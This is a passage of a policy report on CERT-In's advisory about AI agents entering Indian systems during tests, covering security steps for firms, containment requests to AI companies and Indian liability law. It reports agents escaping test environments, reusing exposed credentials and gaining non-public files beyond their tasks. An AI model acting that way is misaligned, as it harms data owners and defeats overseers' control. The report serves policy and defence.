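CERT-In has separate advice for micro, small and medium enterprises. In April it recommended that they turn on automatic updates, use multi-factor authentication and consider managed security services, according to Zee Business. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert* also includes staff training.

Automatic updates are a good choice for a company without its own IT staff. Updates may occasionally break something, so large organisations test them first, but a small company that waits to test them may never install them. Automatic updates typically cover laptops, phones and common office software, but often not middleware that a supplier installed years ago. The company still has to ask the supplier who is responsible for patching that.

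A managed security service watches a small company's systems at night, using staff the company couldn't afford to employ itself. The service needs extensive access to do this, and its own credentials can also leak. The company should at least find out which accounts the service uses and how to cancel them.

CERT-In also publishes a set of 15 "elemental" controls for these enterprises. Seven relate fairly directly to the weaknesses in the October advisory: keeping a list of assets, secure configuration, patching, passwords, access control, logging, and managing supplier risk. The others are network and email security, protection of computers and phones, incident management, staff training, data protection and backups, governance, physical security, and vulnerability audits.

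This is a more realistic starting point than the blueprint, which recommends simulated attacks and AI-assisted monitoring that few small firms could run. But general controls don't point to specific weaknesses. The owner of a shop with a phone app may have a strict password policy and not know that the app contains a secret payment key. Companies that build their own software, or pay someone to build it, also need the October steps on credentials and database permissions.

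Small firms that rent all their software have less to do because they have no code repository to clean and usually no middleware to patch. They can concentrate on who has an account, whether each login needs a second proof of identity, and which outside services hold keys to their data.

### Cheap steps and hard ones

Several of the steps cost almost nothing or take little time. Many online services include multi-factor authentication at no extra charge. GitHub scans public repositories for recognised keys for free, and free tools can search a private repository's history. Restricting a management page to a few trusted addresses can take less than an hour. A developer can replace a key in minutes if only one program uses it, which is a good reason to give each program its own key.

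Finding every API is harder, because the work has no clear end and the people who knew about the old ones may have left. Narrowing cloud roles takes patience and tolerance for occasional failures. Keeping credentials out of databases and configuration files may mean changing old software that its supplier no longer maintains. For a small firm, all of this takes time away from work that brings in money.

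Responding quickly at any hour is probably the hardest part. Sunil Sharma of Sophos told Business Standard that organisations should test their incident response for a "2 am scenario". The blueprint recommends automating parts of the response, such as disconnecting an infected computer from the network, but having a person approve critical actions. Cancelling the key behind a payment system would surely count as critical, so somebody has to be awake to approve it. A firm with one administrator can't have someone awake every night. It could decide in advance which systems the administrator or an outside service may shut down without asking.

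Sharma also advised keeping test systems separate from live ones. Separating them costs little in a new project but can be expensive in an old one. At a minimum, an organisation can use different credentials for its test and live systems, which would block one of the routes attackers used against financial firms.

### How well the steps work

CERT-In has not published a comparison of organisations that followed its advice with ones that didn't. The experts in Business Standard's report gave opinions, and most of them work for companies that sell security products. The evidence for the individual steps comes from other sources and varies in strength.

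The evidence is strongest for multi-factor authentication. Researchers at Microsoft, which sells login systems, reported in 2023 that requiring a second proof of identity cut the risk of account takeover by more than 98%, even when the password had leaked. That result is for people's accounts, so it is weak evidence about the keys that programs use.

Cancelling a key stops the system from accepting it, but getting people to do it is difficult. Demir and colleagues wrote to owners about specific keys, and more than half of those keys still worked almost six months later. CERT-In's general advice to search for keys takes more effort to follow, so fewer people may act on it.

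The evidence for scanning commits is mixed. GitHub began blocking recognised keys in public repositories by default in 2024, yet GitGuardian counted 34% more new leaks in 2025 than in 2024. The number might have been higher without the blocking. Developers can override a warning, and scanners recognise keys with a fixed format much better than ordinary passwords. A scanner could easily miss a database password such as the lender's if it looked like a normal word.

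The Optus breach supports closing old APIs, and the attacks on Palo Alto Networks' firewalls support restricting management pages. These are single cases examined afterwards, but both measures work by removing openings that an intruder could use.

Much of the advice also predates the incidents. In an earlier advisory to all industries, which Mondaq summarises, CERT-In had asked for multi-factor authentication, permissions based on people's jobs, scans for known flaws, and the removal or isolation of old web applications. Some organisations evidently followed this advice only partly or not at all. Repeating it may help those that hadn't heard it, but organisations that lack time or staff need money, simpler products or a regulator's deadline.

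### What the steps cannot prevent

An organisation that completes every step can still have a credential stolen or leaked. Malware on an administrator's laptop can steal a key that was never in a repository, and a contractor can leak one from a repository the organisation doesn't know about. Least privilege limits the damage, and good logs may help the organisation notice.

The steps also do little to prevent fraud in which criminals change a company's payment records so that its own systems send them money. Having a second person check changes to bank details may help more with this than scanning for exposed keys.

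Patching can't fix a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The blueprint's temporary measures apply once somebody has discovered the flaw. Until then, an organisation depends on exposing few systems and noticing odd behaviour.

A repair also can't undo access that has already happened. If an agent read the lender's borrower records in 2024, cancelling the key in 2026 prevents further reading, but whoever ran the agent may still have a copy. The lender can't delete that copy and may never learn that it exists.

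## What was asked of AI companies, and who answers for the access?

CERT-In asked AI companies to keep agents under test away from live systems, and to quickly tell the system's owner and CERT-In if an agent enters one. These requests are only advice. Who is responsible for an agent's access depends mostly on Indian laws written with human intruders in mind.

### The requests to AI companies

Kanchwala reported that CERT-In wanted AI developers and research teams to:

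- keep test environments separate from live systems and restrict their network access
- use fake credentials in tests
- give each run of an agent its own short-lived identity
- keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- stop agents from reusing other organisations' credentials
- notify affected organisations and CERT-In promptly.

CERT-In's advisory asked for "default-deny network egress", according to *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese translation of a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Hindu. Under this setting, the test machines block every outgoing connection except those to destinations that staff have approved. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Singapore's IMDA, a government technology regulator, similarly recommended treating evaluation agents as untrusted and isolating them from the network.

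Fake credentials help when a test needs passwords or keys for the agent to find. They open nothing outside the test, and the company can set an alarm to go off if anyone tries one. But the agents in the Indian cases found real credentials that outsiders had exposed, so fake ones in the test would not have stopped them.

Giving each run its own account makes an agent's actions easier to trace. If 500 runs share one account, a suspicious request could have come from any of them. A separate account's keys also expire soon after its run ends. This expiry applies only to keys that the company issues. If an agent noted another organisation's key in one run, that key would still work in the next.

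The request to block other organisations' credentials addresses that problem. A company could check what its agents send and block anything containing a key it did not issue or approve. Like code scanners, this filter could miss ordinary passwords. It would also need exceptions, since an agent working for a customer may have to log in to outside services with the customer's password.

Good logs are especially important here because the AI companies found every disclosed case through their own reviews. An agent that can run commands on a machine may also be able to delete the logs there, perhaps by accident while clearing space. The company can prevent this by sending each log entry to a separate system that the agent cannot change.

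The word "promptly" in the last request is open to interpretation. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after identifying its first incidents, which is quick for a company checking its facts but slow for an owner whose key still works.

### What a closed test prevents, and what it costs

Suppose an AI company tests whether an agent can find weaknesses in an online shop. It builds a copy of a shop on its own machines, but somebody leaves the key to a real database in the copy's settings. If the machines have open internet access, the agent can log in to that database and read it, perhaps treating it as part of the test. A default-deny network setting would block the connection whether or not the agent treats the database as part of the test.

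An instruction to stay inside the test is weaker, because it works only if the agent understands and follows it. Gowri R (2026) argued in *Agentic AI and Cyber Espionage*, a paper for the New Delhi think tank CAPSS, that companies must use technical controls to enforce the difference between a simulation and a real network. The paper recommended that defence organisations treat a testing agent with internet access like a high-risk insider.

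Closing the network makes tests more work to run. Agents often need to download software or read documentation, so staff have to supply copies, which go out of date, or approve each site. Some tests need the live web. A company can't learn how well an agent researches public spending by giving it 50 saved pages. A closed test may also be less realistic, and an agent that notices this may behave differently than it would with a customer.

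CERT-In wrote that the Indian cases happened during research and evaluation "on the internet". If the agents needed the web for their tasks, the AI companies would have had to redesign the tests as well as change a network setting.

A partial restriction is to let the agent read approved sites but not log in to them. This would stop the agent from using most keys it finds, but would not protect a database on the approved list that anyone can read without logging in. If the list includes a large code-hosting site, the agent can also still find exposed keys there and could use any that work on that site.

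Barriers can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment before entering Hugging Face's live systems, according to a Fortune report that Kanchwala cites. A company therefore has to test its barriers and keep monitoring what crosses them.

### What companies disclosed about other cases

The cases below are useful because the companies or the victims explained more about what went wrong. They are not evidence of who was behind the Indian cases.

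The Hugging Face intrusion began during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, for the test. The models reached credentials that Hugging Face later replaced and a limited set of its internal datasets. IMDA mentions a follow-up under OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, with plans to publish a technical report.

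In Anthropic's case, a third party ran the test environment, which was connected to the live internet by mistake. Gowri R recounts that the Claude models treated real systems as part of a simulated exercise. They exploited basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords. On 9 October 2026, after finding that Claude had also got around restrictions on real websites, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

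The Australian case was different because the agent needed the website it entered for its task. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking for public information about spending on medicines. When the government's Medicare statistics portal did not provide the information, the agent gained access to non-public files. Seth does not identify the weakness it used. Australia opened a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency.

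Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

A default-deny setting suits the Anthropic case, since the test was never meant to reach the internet. It would have done little in Australia, where staff would presumably have approved the portal as a source of public statistics. An agent doing that kind of work needs a limit on what it may try after a website refuses a request. Australia's cyber agency recommends giving agents the minimum permissions for their tasks, having people oversee sensitive actions, and making sure staff can audit actions and reverse them where necessary.

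The Hindu's commentary, in Deshmukh's translation, likens the Australian case to the Indian one because the agents in both went beyond their assigned tasks. CERT-In has not described the Indian agents' tasks, so they may have been ordinary research, as in Australia, or hacking exercises, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. The best protection would depend on which they were.

### What Indian law required in October 2026

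India has no comprehensive AI law. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the government has instead issued guidelines, including a November 2025 set that tells developers to build in security from the design stage. The binding rules come from general laws on computers and personal data.

| Rule | Who it applies to | In force in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for accessing a system without permission (Information Technology Act, section 43) | Whoever accessed it | Yes |
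| Prison or a fine for doing so dishonestly or fraudulently (section 66) | Whoever accessed it | Yes |
| Compensation for losses caused by negligent protection of sensitive personal data (section 43A) | The company that held the data | Yes |
| Report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours (2022 directions) | Organisations that notice an incident or hear of one affecting them | Yes |
| Tell the people affected by a personal data breach (Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023) | The organisation responsible for the data | No |

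**Unauthorised access.** Section 43 covers anyone who accesses a computer, or copies data from it, without permission from the owner or the person in charge. It makes no exception for poorly secured systems and doesn't require intent to harm. Section 75 extends the Act to conduct abroad that involves a computer in India, so an AI company can't avoid the Act simply by running its tests in another country.

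Section 66 makes the same acts a crime only if the person did them dishonestly or fraudulently. The criminals who used agents to make money would easily fit that description. An AI company whose agent strayed during a test probably would not, unless someone there knew what the agent was doing and let it continue.

Both sections refer to a "person", and an agent is not one. A court would probably treat the agent as a tool of the company that ran it, but Indian courts do not appear to have decided this. The company could argue that it never chose to enter the system and had told the agent to do something else.

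An owner who won under section 43 might still receive little. Section 47 requires the official who sets the amount to consider the intruder's gain, the victim's loss and whether the conduct was repeated. If an agent only read some records, the owner may struggle to show a loss. Repetition would count against the AI company, and the agents did reuse credentials.

An organisation must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. If an AI company tells an Indian retailer at 10 a.m. that an agent read the retailer's customer records, the retailer must report the incident by 4 p.m. It will have little time to check the claim, so its first report may contain little more than the AI company's account.

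The AI company may have to report too. In a 2022 FAQ, CERT-In said that any entity that notices an incident should report it, and it applied the directions to foreign companies that serve users in India. On that reading, the disclosures CERT-In called "voluntary" may have been compulsory. CERT-In does not appear to take this position in the October advisory, and a company could argue that the directions were meant for the organisation whose system was entered.

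**Telling the people affected.** The 2023 data protection law will require an organisation to tell each affected person about a breach without delay and to send the Data Protection Board a detailed report within 72 hours. These duties start in May 2027 under the staged timetable the government published in November 2025. Reading personal data without authorisation counts as a breach if it compromises the data's confidentiality.

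Therefore, no general law in October 2026 required the affected organisations to tell people that an agent had read their data. A customer who saw news of CERT-In's advisory had no right to be told whether it concerned them.

### Who is responsible for using an exposed key?

An organisation that publishes a working key is entirely responsible for that mistake. The Hindu's commentary compares such lapses to leaving the front door unlocked or writing a password on a sticky note. Jaydeep Singh works for Kaspersky, a security company that sells protection against intruders. He told the news agency PTI, in remarks that Kanchwala quotes, that organisations should treat AI agents "from day one" as part of their attack surface, which is everything an intruder could try to use.

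Organisations' defences can also make a difference when an agent targets them. In September there were reports of suspected AI agents targeting the Canadian government's public websites. Seth recounts that Canada's Cyber Security Centre found no indication of a compromise and said its defences were designed to block malicious activity whatever its source. This is weak evidence, because nobody confirmed that agents were involved or how hard they tried.

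None of this gives anyone else permission to use an exposed credential. An agent does nothing wrong by reading a public repository that contains a password, but logging in with that password is wrong. CERT-In draws the line at about the same point, asking companies to block the reuse of other organisations' credentials.

It is less clear whether an agent has permission when there is no key. Suppose an agent requests a page from the clinic's database, and a forgotten rule lets anyone read everything. Nobody asks before visiting an ordinary website, so the law has to infer permission from the circumstances. The clinic obviously wants strangers to see its opening hours but not its medical notes. An agent that can understand the notes can probably work that out too, but one collecting thousands of pages at once might not consider it.

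AI companies could also point out that they were not looking for Indian organisations' data, and that they came forward when they found out about the access. Both points should count in their favour in deciding any penalty, but neither changes whether the access was authorised. The people whose records the agent read also had no part in the company's experiment.

The organisation is responsible to its customers for reasonable security, and the AI company is responsible to outsiders for keeping its tests within their limits. If an agent uses an exposed key to read 10,000 customer records, both have failed and neither failure excuses the other, so the customers could reasonably complain about either.

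AI companies can prevent repeats of the cases that arose in testing more easily than Indian organisations can. A handful of developers can restrict their own test networks, whereas thousands of organisations would each have to find every key they have ever exposed. Organisations still have to do that work, because criminals will not follow CERT-In's advice on testing.

Other companies may share the blame. A contractor may have leaked the key, and another firm may have set up the test environment, as happened at Anthropic. Contracts between these companies could decide who pays in the end, though the affected customers are not parties to them.

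### Should CERT-In have named the companies?

The Hindu's commentary called for CERT-In to name the companies and developers responsible for every reported intrusion and publish the details, and for the IT ministry to open an inquiry. It reported that a search of the leading AI developers' official statements had found no mention of access to Indian systems. OpenAI published its account of the Australian case only after the Hugging Face intrusion had forced it to investigate, and the account mentioned no other country's systems.

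The most serious concern in the commentary is that nobody may have told the owners. In Australia, the first notice was a private email to one government agency, and the AI companies may have reported the Indian cases the same way.

CERT-In has not explained why it withheld the names, but there are good reasons for some secrecy. It learned of these cases only through the AI companies' reports, and a company that expects bad publicity and lawsuits may search its old test logs less thoroughly or ask its lawyers whether it has to report. Naming a victim while its key still works would also show criminals where to look.

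Security researchers follow a similar custom when they find a software flaw. They tell the maker privately and publish the details after the maker has had time to repair it. PIB lists "institutionalising responsible vulnerability disclosure" among CERT-In's roles. The custom supports delaying publication, but researchers normally do publish, and the custom depends on telling whoever has to make the repair.

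The argument about discouraging disclosure is also weaker than it was a year ago, because OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' intrusions under their own names in 2026. However, they chose the timing and wording themselves, which is easier than having a government do it.

B. Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the technology institute IIT Madras, would rather not depend on companies' goodwill. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, an October newspaper article by Ravindran and Joshi (2026), repeated their earlier case for mandatory incident reporting and independent checks on AI systems. A year earlier, before the Indian cases became public, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) had proposed a reporting system for discussion.

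Reporting can be mandatory without companies being named publicly. Organisations already have to report incidents to CERT-In, which does not routinely publish their names. The agency could require AI companies to report in the same way, keep the reports confidential for a fixed period, and still insist that every affected owner be told immediately.

The case for withholding the victims' names is strong, at least until they have cancelled their keys and checked their systems. It is weaker for the AI companies' names, since publishing those would not lead criminals to an exposed system. CERT-In could also have published the number of cases and the months they occurred without identifying anyone.

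### What the government has done since

The IT ministry does not appear to have announced the inquiry called for in The Hindu's commentary. In early November, CERT-In published guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. The guidelines sort these systems into four levels of risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply equally to small firms and start-ups.

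The guidelines are written as requirements, but Hindustan Times found that they do not state their legal basis, when they take effect or the consequences of ignoring them. An AI company could therefore treat them as advice, like the October requests. Small firms have more reason to worry, because a large customer may demand an audit even if the law does not require one.

CERT-In has also begun using a restricted AI model itself. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* cites a senior official as saying that the agency was testing the model's ability to find software flaws. The tests used limited data in an isolated environment, much as CERT-In had told AI companies to do, and the agency would probably expand them gradually if they proved useful. The arrangement means that CERT-In now depends on an AI developer for access to a tool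 it wants, while having to judge how well such developers control their agents. It is not evidence of whose agents entered the Indian systems.

India has limited power to act alone because many of the leading AI companies are American. The Information Technology Act covers acts committed abroad, but Indian officials would need foreign cooperation to inspect a test environment in California or collect a penalty from a company with no assets in India. In a November piece for CSIS, Goswamy described the Indian and US governments' response as an early test of whether they can manage the risks of frontier AI together.
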